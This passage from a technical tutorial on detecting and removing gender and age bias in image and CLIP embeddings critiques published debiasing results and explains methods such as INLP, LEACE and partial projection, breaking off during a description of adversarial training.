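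The choice should depend on what the sheet is for. Projection length shows which embeddings a subtraction would change most. For a system that compares images by cosine similarity, uncentred cosine is closer to what affects the results. If the two rankings share few images, both sheets are worth looking at.

### Ranking within each class

In a collection of sports photographs, most footballers may be men and most gymnasts women. A sheet for the whole collection could then show football at one end and gymnastics at the other, making it impossible to tell whether b stands for gender or sport. Ranking only the footballers solves this. If men are at one end and women at the other, b contains gender, whereas a split between close-ups and distant figures means it contains something else. Ranking the women separately is also useful, because any difference between the ends, such as short and long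 hair, can't come from the gender label.

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), Jain, Lawrence and colleagues used one direction per class to find out why a classifier made mistakes. They trained the classifier to distinguish young from old faces on a subset of CelebA that they selected so that most old people were men and most young people were women. For each class, they then trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the faces that the age classifier got right from those it got wrong.

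The second classifier received no information about gender, but the sheets still showed a gender pattern. Among the old faces, the images at the "right" end showed men and those at the "wrong" end showed women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely mistakes. Ranking the images within each class made the pattern easier to see, because a single ranking would have put old women and young men at the same end.

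Jain and colleagues also found captions for their directions automatically. They embedded a general caption r, such as "a photo of a person", and many specific captions c, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". They subtracted r from each c to leave only what the specific caption adds, then chose the captions for which (c − r) / ‖c − r‖ lay furthest along the direction.

One test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, with one kind of animal or object made rare in each of 20 broader classes. The top caption named the rare kind in 80% of the classes, and one of the top two did in 95%. A caption can point to something that a person looking at the sheet has overlooked, but the method can only choose among the captions it receives, so it can't find a lighting difference if none of them mentions lighting.

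### A worked case from emotion recognition

Wang and colleagues (not the group that defined model leakage) applied the pair formula to random faces in their 2022 paper. They also used most-biased images to test whether they had removed gender and age from their system's image embeddings. The system recognises a speaker's emotion from words and video, and it uses EfficientNet, a pretrained image classifier, to turn the video images into embeddings.

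They removed gender and age from the image embeddings in two steps. The first, Visual Hard Debias, subtracts each embedding's projection onto the direction b estimated from IMDB-WIKI pairs. Because the pairs were random, b may reflect the background instead.

The second step, Projection Debias, uses four groups of faces: female, male, young and old. For each group i, it computes the first principal component uᵢ of the group's embeddings. It then subtracts all four projections from the embedding ṽ that the first step produced:

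v̂ = ṽ − sum over the four groups of (uᵢ · ṽ) uᵢ

To check the result, Wang and colleagues selected the 100, 300 and 500 most-biased images by their cosine with the bias direction. They split these into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places each point with the nearer of two centres and then moves each centre to the average of its points, until nothing changes. The table gives the percentage of images for which the clusters matched the attribute:

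| Images | Top 100 | Top 300 | Top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, before | 74.3 | 70.8 | 64.5 |
| Gender, after | 61.0 | 59.3 | 53.3 |
| Age, before | 67.2 | 62.3 | 59.6 |
| Age, after | 60.7 | 53.8 | 52.5 |

All six percentages fell, so the clusters matched the attributes less well afterwards. Wang and colleagues conclude that they had mitigated gender and age bias, but there are several reasons to doubt this stronger claim.

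One is that the clusters did not match gender well even before debiasing. Chance is 50%, or slightly more, because k-means clusters are unlabeled and the tester chooses the better of the two possible matches. With 200 images, clusters unrelated to gender would score about 53% on average. The gender score for the top 500 images could therefore fall only about 14 points before reaching chance. In the same paper, the clusters for the 100 most gendered words in GloVe, a set of word embeddings, matched gender at 100% before debiasing and 86% after.

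The paper doesn't specify whether it compared the image clusters with the IMDB-WIKI labels or with the two ends of the ranking. If it used the labels, their errors may explain part of the weak initial match. If it used the ends of the ranking, something other than b accounted for much of the variation even among the most-biased images. In either case, the direction doesn't look like a clean measure of gender.

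Projection Debias is also hard to justify. It removes the main variation within each group, which may not be what separates the groups. For example, photos of men may differ from each other mainly in lighting, and so may photos of women. The four directions need not be perpendicular either. If all four groups vary mainly in lighting, the directions are almost the same, and the formula subtracts nearly the same component four times.

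This can lower the clustering score without removing any gender. Suppose an embedding has two numbers:

- The first averages 1 for men and −1 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each gender.
- The second records brightness, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in every group.

If age affects neither number, brightness varies the most within each of the four groups. Projection Debias then turns a brightness of x into x − 4x = −3x and leaves the first number unchanged.

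| | Best division into two clusters | Match with gender | Accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Projection Debias | Men and women | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| After Projection Debias | Bright and dark pictures | 50% | 97.7% |

The clusters no longer match gender, but only because brightness now varies three times as much. Visual Hard Debias would have removed gender from these embeddings. The paper doesn't report clustering results for the two methods separately, so readers can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

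Even a sound subtraction can mix the clusters yet leave plenty of information about the attribute in the embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, had already found such remaining information in word embeddings. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, excluding words such as "mother" that have a gender by definition. After debiasing with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, splitting the words into two clusters still recovered their original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

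They say this happens because the subtraction hardly changes the similarities between most words. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They conclude that a gender direction can measure a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it. The same could happen with images if pictures of women stay close together because of hair, makeup or clothing that b only partly captures.

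Wang and colleagues also measured what the removal did to emotion recognition. They used IEMOCAP, a set of emotional dialogues, and MELD, which consists of scenes from the television series *Friends*. The scores are F1, a combination of precision and recall, in percent:

| Bias removed from | IEMOCAP | MELD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.29 | 56.35 |
| Images only | 57.61 | 55.09 |
| Text only | 57.56 | 55.64 |
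| Images and text | 56.23 | 54.25 |

Removing gender and age from the images lowered the score by 0.68 points on IEMOCAP and 1.26 on MELD. These losses are small, roughly equivalent to 11 of IEMOCAP's 1,623 test utterances and 33 of MELD's 2,610. The paper gives only one score for each setting, so the difference on IEMOCAP could be noise from training.

Wang and colleagues explain the losses by saying that human emotions contain prejudice, so removing bias makes emotions harder to recognise. A simpler explanation is that the subtraction also removed information needed for the task. If b encodes smiles or head angle, removing it would hurt emotion recognition whether or not the emotions involve prejudice. Subtracting random directions would have been a useful control. Comparing the errors for men and women before and after the subtraction would also have helped, because an overall F1 score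 can't show whether the system became fairer.

### What a t-SNE plot can show

Wang and colleagues also plotted the 300 most-biased images with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The two groups looked more mixed after debiasing. Such before-and-after plots are common in this field but are weak evidence.

The algorithm works in three steps. It starts by converting the distances between embeddings into probabilities that one point would choose another as its neighbour:

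p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / sum over k ≠ i of exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The user sets a perplexity, roughly the number of close neighbours, and the algorithm chooses a separate width σᵢ for each point to match it. It then averages p(j | i) and p(i | j) and divides by the number of points to get one value pᵢⱼ for each pair.

Next, it places the points on a plane and computes similar values from their positions y:

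qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / sum of the same expression over all pairs

Finally, it moves the points to minimise the sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) over all pairs. The sum grows a lot when close neighbours end up far apart, but only a little when distant points end up close together. The plot therefore preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested the algorithm on data with a known structure:

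- A cluster ten times as spread out as another looked about the same size, because σᵢ adapts to the local density.
- With a low perplexity, three clusters looked equally far apart even though one pair was five times as far apart as another.
- With a perplexity of 2, random noise in 100 dimensions formed clumps that looked like real clusters.
- Some data gave very different plots on different runs with the same settings.

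The usual advice is to try several perplexities between 5 and 50 and to repeat each run. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that the structure in a plot is real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) points out that some plots are extremely stable even though they overfit noise.

t-SNE plots can mislead even with good settings. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of p(j | i) by the same factor. If points are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 gives 101 and 109, or distances of 10.05 and 10.44. Points in different clusters are now only 4% further apart than points in the same cluster, but t-SNE can draw exactly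 the same two islands. Two clear islands before debiasing therefore don't show how strongly the embeddings separate men from women.

The opposite error, where t-SNE hides real structure, matters more after debiasing. Bergam and colleagues took data with two real clusters, which t-SNE drew correctly, and added one point at the centre, which made the clusters disappear from the plot. They also prove that t-SNE can't draw one point very far from all the others, so the most extreme image in a collection may look ordinary.

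Groups can also look mixed because t-SNE relies on distances. In the 512-dimensional example, a linear probe along the true gender direction is 97.7% accurate. But the other 511 dimensions contribute so much to the distances that a person is closer to a random person of the same gender than to one of the other gender in only about 58% of comparisons. A t-SNE plot could therefore easily mix men and women.

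Published results include similar mismatches. Alvi and colleagues trained an age classifier to ignore gender and concluded that they had removed the bias because men and women were mixed in a t-SNE plot. In another experiment, they removed gender, ancestral origin and pose together, and a classifier could still predict gender from the embeddings with 56% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023) debiased CLIP in *DeAR* and took overlapping points in t-SNE plots as a sign that the groups had become indistinguishable. On the dataset they plotted, the gender skew for negative captions had fallen only from 0.21 to 0.19.

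A histogram of bias scores displays the original embeddings more reliably than a t-SNE plot, because it shows how much the two groups overlap along the bias direction b and doesn't depend on a perplexity setting. Subtracting the component along b makes every score zero, so a histogram of the altered embeddings needs a new direction, estimated from those embeddings and tested on people who weren't used to estimate it.

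### Attribution maps, generated faces and single features

A sheet shows what the images at each end have in common, but not which part of an image produced its score. Three other displays can help with that:

| Display | Hair and clothing | Pose | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | Highlights the region | Hard to recognise | Hard to recognise |
| Generated series | Tests hair; clothing only if the generator can change it | Tests the effect directly | Tests the effect directly |
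| Top images for one feature | May separate a beard from a necktie | Visible if a feature responds to it | Visible if a feature responds to it |

An attribution map colours the parts of an image that most affect a score. A simple way to make one is to cover one small patch at a time and recompute the score, v · b. If covering the hair lowers the score a lot, the map highlights the hair. Seth and colleagues mapped which parts of stock photographs affected their match with words such as "doctor". The original CLIP relied on the face and hair, while the debiased version relied more on objects such as a stethoscope. That is the desired change, but a few example photographs can't show how often it happens.

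These maps are easy to misread. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them and knew whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption. They showed attribution maps to 50 people, who correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. *Explaining in Style* (2021) adds that maps can't properly show properties without a fixed place in the image, such as size or colour. If b contains lighting, the map may highlight the whole face, which looks the same as if the face itself mattered.

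Generated images avoid this problem because we can change one property at a time. For example, we can generate the same face with short hair and with long hair, compute both embeddings, and subtract one bias score from the other. If the scores differ by 0.6, and the average scores for men and women differ by 2, then hair length alone shifts the score by 30% of the gender gap.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, generated series of faces that vary in hair length, skin tone, age and gender. They asked people to rate random faces from an image generator, used the ratings to find a direction for each attribute in the generator's space, and moved along these directions in equal steps. The encoder has a different space, so the generated faces still have to go through it to get a bias score.

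Tests of two gender classifiers on ordinary photographs of politicians suggested that gender and skin colour affected the error rate. Tests on the series of generated faces suggested instead that gender, hair length, age and facial hair affected it. Almost no light-skinned women in the photographs had short hair, so the effect of hair length could easily look like an effect of skin colour.

Pose and lighting can be tested in the same way. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) used a generator to vary head angle, age, hair colour, lighting and expression separately, and tracked how the embedding moved. *Explaining in Style* trains a generator together with a classifier, then searches for the generator settings that change the classifier's output most, so it doesn't need a list of properties in advance. For classifiers of perceived gender and age, the search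 found several visible changes that a user can apply one at a time. The same method could presumably explain a bias score if the score replaced the classifier's output.

With CLIP, a direction in the embedding space can even be turned into pictures. Jain and colleagues gradually rotated the embedding of a general caption towards their direction or its opposite, then gave the result to an image generator that accepts CLIP embeddings. This displays the direction itself, but everything along it changes at once, so hair and makeup may change together.

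As with synthetic pairs, the main risk is that the generator changes more than it should. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) warns that generators trained on pictures of celebrities change other attributes along with the intended one, and it uses a mathematical rule to change only skin colour. Balakrishnan and colleagues kept the generator but asked people to rate the finished images so that they could account for unintended changes, which is a sensible precaution for any series.

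The last display method splits each embedding into many sparse features, most of which are zero for any given image, and shows the images that activate one feature most strongly. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) look for features that are active in at least 90% of one group's images but in less than 90% of every other group's. From these, they choose the one with the highest average activation in that group.

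This rule finds features that are associated with a group, but it doesn't identify what they represent. A feature associated with women could respond to long hair, makeup or a certain style of portrait. Looking at its top images can help distinguish these, especially if the sheet also includes men who activate the feature and women who don't. If those men all have long hair and those women all have short hair, the feature probably responds to long hair.

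## Removing the attribute with a linear projection

A linear projection removes the same directions from every embedding and leaves the encoder unchanged. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the directions and how much of each they remove.

### Subtracting one direction

The simplest method is the subtraction described earlier, which replaces each embedding v with v − (v · b) b. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) calls it Mean Projection when b is the difference of means. Estimating b requires labelled pictures, but the subtraction doesn't, so it also works on pictures of people whose gender is unrecorded.

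Scaling the embeddings back to length 1 can undo part of the removal. Suppose two men have the embeddings (0.53, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.53, 0.6, −0.6), and two women both have (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The group averages differ only in the first number. Deleting it leaves (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.6) for the men and (0.6, 0) for the women, so both groups average (0.6, 0). After rescaling, the men are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) and the women at (1, 0), and a linear probe can separate the two groups perfectly. Tests of the removal should therefore use the final, rescaled embeddings.

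### Iterative Nullspace Projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, get their directions from probes. Their method, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute.
2. Subtract each embedding's projection onto the probe's weights, which makes this probe useless.
3. Train a new probe on the altered embeddings, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common group.

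The nullspace in the name is the set of vectors for which the weighted sum is zero. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so with two groups, n rounds remove n dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings. A linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. They conclude that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

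### Why one probe direction barely helps

That conclusion is consistent with the earlier result that, for two groups, subtracting the difference of means is enough to stop every linear probe, because the direction that best detects gender may not be the direction in which the groups' means differ. In the earlier example, the two directions differed because the numbers were correlated, but numbers on different scales have the same effect.

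Suppose an embedding has two independent, normally distributed numbers:

| | Men's average | Women's average | Standard deviation within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Second number | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Both numbers predict gender equally well, since the gender averages are four standard deviations apart for each. But the second number is on a scale ten times smaller, so the best probe gives it ten times the weight. The probe's weights point along (1, 10), while the difference of means points along (10, 1).

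| Direction removed | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| The probe's weights, (1, 10) | 97.6% |
| The difference of means, (10, 1) | 50% |

Removing the probe's direction deletes most of the second number but leaves the first almost unchanged, and the first alone is enough to predict gender. A second round of INLP would remove the remaining gender information, but only by deleting the one dimension that is left. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with different spreads and correlations, so INLP can take many rounds.

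Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the word embedding experiments and found the same pattern. One Mean Projection prevented linear classification by gender about as well as INLP did after 10 to 15 rounds. Their probe was a support vector machine, whose weights depend mostly on the words near the boundary between the groups and little on the rest. A few extreme embeddings can shift the averages that Mean Projection uses. A multidimensional version of the median would be more robust, but it requires too much computation for hundreds of dimensions.

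INLP did better on some other tests. In one word association test, the effect size was 0.008 after INLP and 0.173 after Mean Projection. However, Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements by following Mean Projection with random projections. An association score can therefore fall simply because dimensions are missing, so a fair comparison should include removing random directions.

### LEACE

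According to the main theorem of *LEACE*, these three conditions are equivalent:

- All groups have the same average embedding.
- Every number in the embedding has zero covariance with every group label.
- No linear predictor of the group has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

The first condition implies the third. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average embedding, and with a convex loss, the average loss within the group is at least the loss at that average output. So if all groups have the same average embedding, always guessing the output for that embedding does at least as well as the predictor. Conversely, if the averages differ, logistic regression can do better than the best constant guess by putting a small weight along the difference.

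Equal group averages don't always reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Suppose three men have the scores −1, −1 and 2, and three women have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero. But the rule "below zero means man" still classifies four of the six people correctly.

Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

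r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding. W whitens the embeddings, P keeps only the directions that covary with the labels after whitening, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from x removes the attribute.

For two groups, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · δ)] δ

where δ is the difference of means and w = Σ⁻¹δ has the direction of the ideal probe's weights. LEACE therefore combines the two directions from the example. It uses the probe's direction to calculate how far to move an embedding and the difference of means as the direction of the move.

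In that example, Mean Projection moves a man at (3, 0.2) to (0.01, −0.10), while LEACE moves him to (0.5, −0.05), which preserves more of his distance from the average man. Both methods make the group averages equal, but the average squared change is 5.0 for Mean Projection and 4.5 for LEACE.

In an experiment with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from a language model's embeddings. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing.

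A further experiment on text shows why the finished system needs testing. The researchers removed gender from embeddings of short biographies and used them to predict people's professions:

| | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the profession classifier retrained | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The gap is the equal opportunity difference, combined over all professions. Retraining the classifier brought back about two thirds of the reduction.

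### Two limits of the guarantee

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that LEACE guarantees equal averages only on the data used to fit it. On new pictures, errors in the estimated averages leave part of the difference in place. In the earlier example with 512 independent numbers and group averages 4 apart, the effect is large:

| Pictures per group | Share of the difference left | Best possible linear probe on new people |
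|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 56% |

In all three cases, a logistic regression probe fitted and tested on the original pictures would not detect the attribute. For a strong attribute, the remaining difference depends mainly on the ratio of dimensions to pictures, so an embedding with more dimensions needs more labelled pictures.

The other limit is that LEACE equalises the average embeddings of men and women over the whole collection, but not within each class. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons, and that within each gender, surgeons score 1 higher than non-surgeons along some direction. For men and women to have the same overall average, women must score 0.6 higher than men of the same profession. Someone who knows the profession can then use the score to predict gender.

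He and colleagues prove that if the task label and the attribute are associated, no embedding that keeps a linear signal for the task can have equal averages across attribute groups both overall and within every class. After applying LEACE, they found that the attribute leaked within classes in all four encoders they tested on CelebA.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the groups' averages within each class. With two classes and two groups, it removes at most two directions. Gender remains predictable to the extent that profession predicts it, so TC-LEACE suits a system that should recognise surgeons equally well in both groups, but not one that must hide gender altogether. Ravfogel and colleagues pursue a similar goal by training the probe in each round of INLP on one randomly chosen class.

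### Replacing selected numbers

Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID) edits individual numbers in the embedding. As *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* describes it, the method has three steps:

1. Train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the attribute, and select the numbers that matter most to its predictions.
2. Find the pictures for which the forest is unsure, and average each selected number over them.
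3. Replace the selected numbers in every new embedding with these averages.

The averages should be neutral because they come from pictures that were hard for the forest to classify. The method works best if a few numbers in the embedding contain most of the information about the attribute and little else, and if they are the same few numbers in every dataset.

The 2025 paper tests these assumptions on CLIP embeddings of 512 numbers, selecting the 100 most important numbers for each attribute:

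| Lists compared | Numbers in common | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 31 | 19.5 |
| Gender and race | 37 | 19.5 |
| Age and race | 20 | 19.5 |
| Age, gender and race | 11 | 3.8 |
| Gender in FairFace and gender in FACET | 40 | 19.5 |

The paper calls the overlap between attributes severe, but age and race overlap no more than expected by chance. Replacing a number that two attributes share can still damage both, even if they share it by chance.

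We also can't tell how much the choice of numbers depends on the dataset. Only 40 of the 100 numbers selected for gender on FairFace are also selected on FACET, so SFID would replace many of the wrong numbers on FACET. But some of this mismatch might appear even between two forests trained on different halves of FairFace, because the choice between numbers with similar information is almost arbitrary, and we don't have that comparison.

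### Removing several probe directions

The paper's method, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), uses INLP to find several directions and removes them all from the embeddings. It then adds back the average component of low-confidence pictures in those directions. This component is the same for everyone, so it doesn't reveal anyone's gender, but it keeps the embeddings closer to the region where CLIP normally places pictures.

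The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on FairFace, in percent:

| Removed | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.7 | 60.2 | 71.4 |
| Gender, with SFID | 94.0 | 59.9 | 71.3 |
| 1 gender direction | 92.9 | 60.2 | 71.4 |
| 5 gender directions | 67.7 | 60.1 | 71.5 |
| 10 gender directions | 59.3 | 59.8 | 71.5 |
| 5 age directions | 94.0 | 30.0 | 69.6 |
| 10 age directions | 55.5 | 29.6 | 30.8 |

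SFID replaced 100 of the 512 numbers in each embedding, but the accuracy of predicting gender fell by less than one point. SPD removed much more of the gender information using only five directions, and age and race remained about as easy to predict as before.

The paper also concludes that the attribute doesn't lie along a single direction, because removing the first direction had little effect. That doesn't follow, because the first direction came from a probe, and a probe's direction can miss most of the difference between the groups, as in the two-number example. Mean Projection or LEACE would have been the natural comparison, but the experiments include neither.

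Removing too many directions can damage other attributes, as the age results show. Removing the second five age directions lowered age accuracy by only 0.4 points, but it lowered gender accuracy from 94.0% to 55.5% and race accuracy from 69.6% to 30.8%. FairFace's age bins are uneven in size, so an age accuracy of 30% may be no better than always guessing the largest bin. If so, removing the first five directions had already eliminated everything about age that a linear probe could use. Removing five random directions out of 512 would hardly have affected gender accuracy, so the second five must have overlapped substantially with gender information.

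The effect was much smaller on an actual task, using CLIP ViT-B/32 to assign FACET pictures to 52 occupations. Removing five directions reduced the average demographic parity gap between men and women from 11.60 ± 0.93 to 9.94 ± 0.76 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.3%. SFID reduced the gap to 10.15 ± 0.85 points with almost no loss of accuracy, and three other methods reduced it to between 10.37 and 10.80.

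These error bars overlap, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. They come from resampling the pictures, so a direct test of the differences between methods could be more precise. The comparison between SFID and SPD is more informative. Gender was still easy to predict after SFID and much harder to predict after SPD, but the two methods had similar outcome gaps, so reducing leakage further did little to narrow the gap here.

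### Fitting the removal to each query

A single gender direction may not suit every search, since the visible differences between male and female nurses may not match those between male and female firefighters. Test-time methods therefore calculate the correction when a query arrives. For example, the query "a photo of a nurse" might have an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with pictures of female nurses and 0.24 with pictures of male nurses. Such a method takes the difference between the two groups' average embeddings and subtracts the query's projection onto that difference, which makes the two average similarities equal.

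BendVLM, a method of this kind, makes embeddings perpendicular to an attribute-specific subspace and equalises their similarity scores across groups, according to *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*. It solves an optimisation problem for every query, which is slow for a busy search engine, and its success depends on the query's meaning.

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* replaces the optimisation with a formula. Its attribute subspace comes from the differences between the gendered prompts described earlier.

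The method then removes only part of the attribute. It splits an embedding e of length 1 into a part inside the attribute subspace, with length p, and a neutral part perpendicular to it, with length q. The new embedding u also has length 1:

u = α × (direction of the attribute part) + √(1 − α²) × (direction of the neutral part)

With α = p, nothing changes. With α = 0, the attribute part disappears completely. In between, the remaining attribute part has length α, and the loss of similarity to the original embedding is

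V(α) = 1 − cos(u, e) = 1 − αp − √(1 − α²) q

The method divides each of these two quantities by its largest possible value and chooses the α at which they are equal:

α / p = V(α) / (1 − q)

This equation has an exact solution. For p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, it gives α = 0.24, so the attribute part shrinks from 0.6 to 0.24. Similarity falls by 0.08, compared with 0.20 for complete removal.

The formula always keeps at least 38% of the attribute part, and close to 38% when that part is small. In practice, the fraction kept is therefore nearly the same for every embedding, even though the formula calculates it separately for each one. The paper calls the solution Pareto-optimal, meaning that we can't reduce the attribute part further without losing more similarity, but this is true of every α from 0 to p, including the choice to change nothing. Weighting the two goals equally is a reasonable default,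 but the mathematics doesn't require it.

The paper also limits how much the cosine between a picture and a text can change:

change ≤ √(2V for the picture) + √(2V for the text)

If p is 0.6 for both, the limit is 0.8, which is too loose to be useful. Even with p = 0.1, the limit is 0.12, which could be enough to reorder search results. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee covers similarity in the embedding space, not accuracy on a task.

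The measured losses were small. The table gives results for a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14:

| | Original | SFID | Full projection of text | Closed-form method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair colour, F1 | 54.0 | 52.8 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| CelebA, largest equal opportunity gap | 45.0 | 41.6 | 42.1 | 40.1 |
| FACET occupations, F1 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 68.6 | 70.7 |
| FACET, average equal opportunity gap | 8.9 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
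| Flickr30K, correct picture in the first 5 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 84.4 | 90.4 |
| Flickr30K, MaxSkew@1000 | 0.203 | 0.136 | 0.141 | 0.118 |

All values except MaxSkew are percentages. The CelebA gap compares four groups defined by both gender and age.

The closed-form method preserved task performance best, but another method was slightly fairer on each of the three datasets. The differences were at most 0.2 percentage points for the gaps in the table and 0.001 for MaxSkew.

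It is less clear that partial removal explains the improvement. The "full projection of text" in the table also removes content such as "doctor", and it leaves the pictures unchanged. A fairer comparison would set α to 0 and keep everything else the same. The main ablation study varies the prompts, the language model and the choice between pictures and text, but not α.

### How many directions to remove

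Linearly erasing an attribute with K groups requires removing at most K − 1 directions. Erasing gender and FairFace's nine age bins separately therefore removes up to 1 + 8 = 9 directions, while erasing all 18 gender-age combinations removes up to 17.

LEACE also works with exact ages, and for these, removing one direction eliminates the linear relationship between the embeddings and age. Adding squared age as a second label also eliminates a quadratic relationship, but requires removing a second direction.

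Methods that aim for more than equal averages have no such natural limit. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) learn a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions as similar as possible, so that nonlinear probes fail as well. They let the user choose how many dimensions to keep and say that no single number is best for every purpose.

With INLP, the number of directions has to come from experiments. For another version of CLIP, ResNet-50, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* reports these search results on Flickr30K:

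| Directions removed | Correct picture ranked first | Skew@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.2% | 0.188 |
| 1 | 57.1% | 0.161 |
| 3 | 57.0% | 0.153 |
| 5 | 57.0% | 0.118 |
| 7 | 55.5% | 0.117 |
| 10 | 55.3% | 0.117 |

Removing five directions looks best, because removing more lowers accuracy without reducing skew further. However, the standard deviations of the skew values are between 0.08 and 0.10, so the improvement from three directions to five could be due to chance.

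A sensible procedure is to remove one direction at a time, checking on separate validation images how well the target attribute and other attributes can still be predicted and how well the embeddings perform their task. Removal stops when the target attribute no longer gets harder to predict, or when any other result gets noticeably worse. The final test needs images that were not used to decide when to stop.

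Another option is to remove more directions, but only partly. Mohsin and colleagues used INLP to reduce differences between Indian states in CLIP embeddings, then moved each embedding only part of the way to its projected position. The states' average similarity to prompts about Indian people then varied about 37% less, while accuracy on other datasets fell by less than 1.5% on average.

### Images, text or both

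Face verification and ordinary image classifiers use no text, so only the image embeddings need editing. For image generators that take their input from CLIP's text encoder, only the text embeddings need editing. When a system compares images with text, as in photo search, either the image or the text embeddings can be edited.

If an orthogonal projection removes the whole component along the attribute direction, applying it to either the picture's or the query's embedding has the same effect on their dot product as applying it to both. Suppose a picture has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and a query has (0.8, 0.6), with gender in the first number. Their dot product is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Setting the first number to zero in either embedding or both leaves 0.48, because a component contributes to the dot product only if it is nonzero in both embeddings.

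Scaling the image embeddings back to length 1 can change the order of the results, though, because it multiplies each similarity by a different factor, whereas scaling the query multiplies them all by the same factor and keeps the order. Editing only the query is simpler for a large photo collection because it leaves the stored embeddings unchanged.

When the projection removes only part of the attribute, editing both the image and text embeddings has a stronger effect than editing one. If each edit keeps 40% of the gender component, one edit leaves 40% of gender's contribution to the dot product, and two leave 16%. The closed-form method's ablation study fits this pattern. Editing only the image embeddings gave a MaxSkew@1000 of 0.134 on Flickr30K, editing only the text embeddings gave 0.133, and editing both gave 0.118.

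Queries that specify gender, such as "a male nurse", should keep that information. Removing it from the stored image embeddings would make those searches worse. If the system edits only the query embeddings, it can apply the projection to "a nurse" and leave "a male nurse" unchanged.

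## Removing the attribute with trained networks and sparse features

Linear projections remove only what a linear probe can use, so a nonlinear probe may still predict gender afterwards. A network can instead be trained to produce embeddings that reveal less about the attribute. Training can remove nonlinear information too, but it usually takes more labelled pictures and computation, and the result depends on settings that are hard to choose in advance.

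### Training against a critic

In adversarial training, two networks have opposite goals. The predictor turns a picture into an embedding h and uses h for its task, such as recognising objects. The critic tries to predict the person's gender from h. Each round of training has two steps:

1. The critic changes its weights to lower its own loss, L_critic, while the predictor stays fixed.
2. The predictor changes its weights to lower a combined loss, while the critic stays fixed:

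L = L_task − λ L_critic

Because of the minus sign, the predictor's combined loss falls as the critic's loss rises. The number λ sets how much task performance to give up for this. Suppose a change to the predictor raises the task loss by 0.02 and the critic's loss by 0.10. Training favors the change with λ = 0.5, because the combined loss falls by 0.03, but not with λ = 0.1, because it rises by 0.01.

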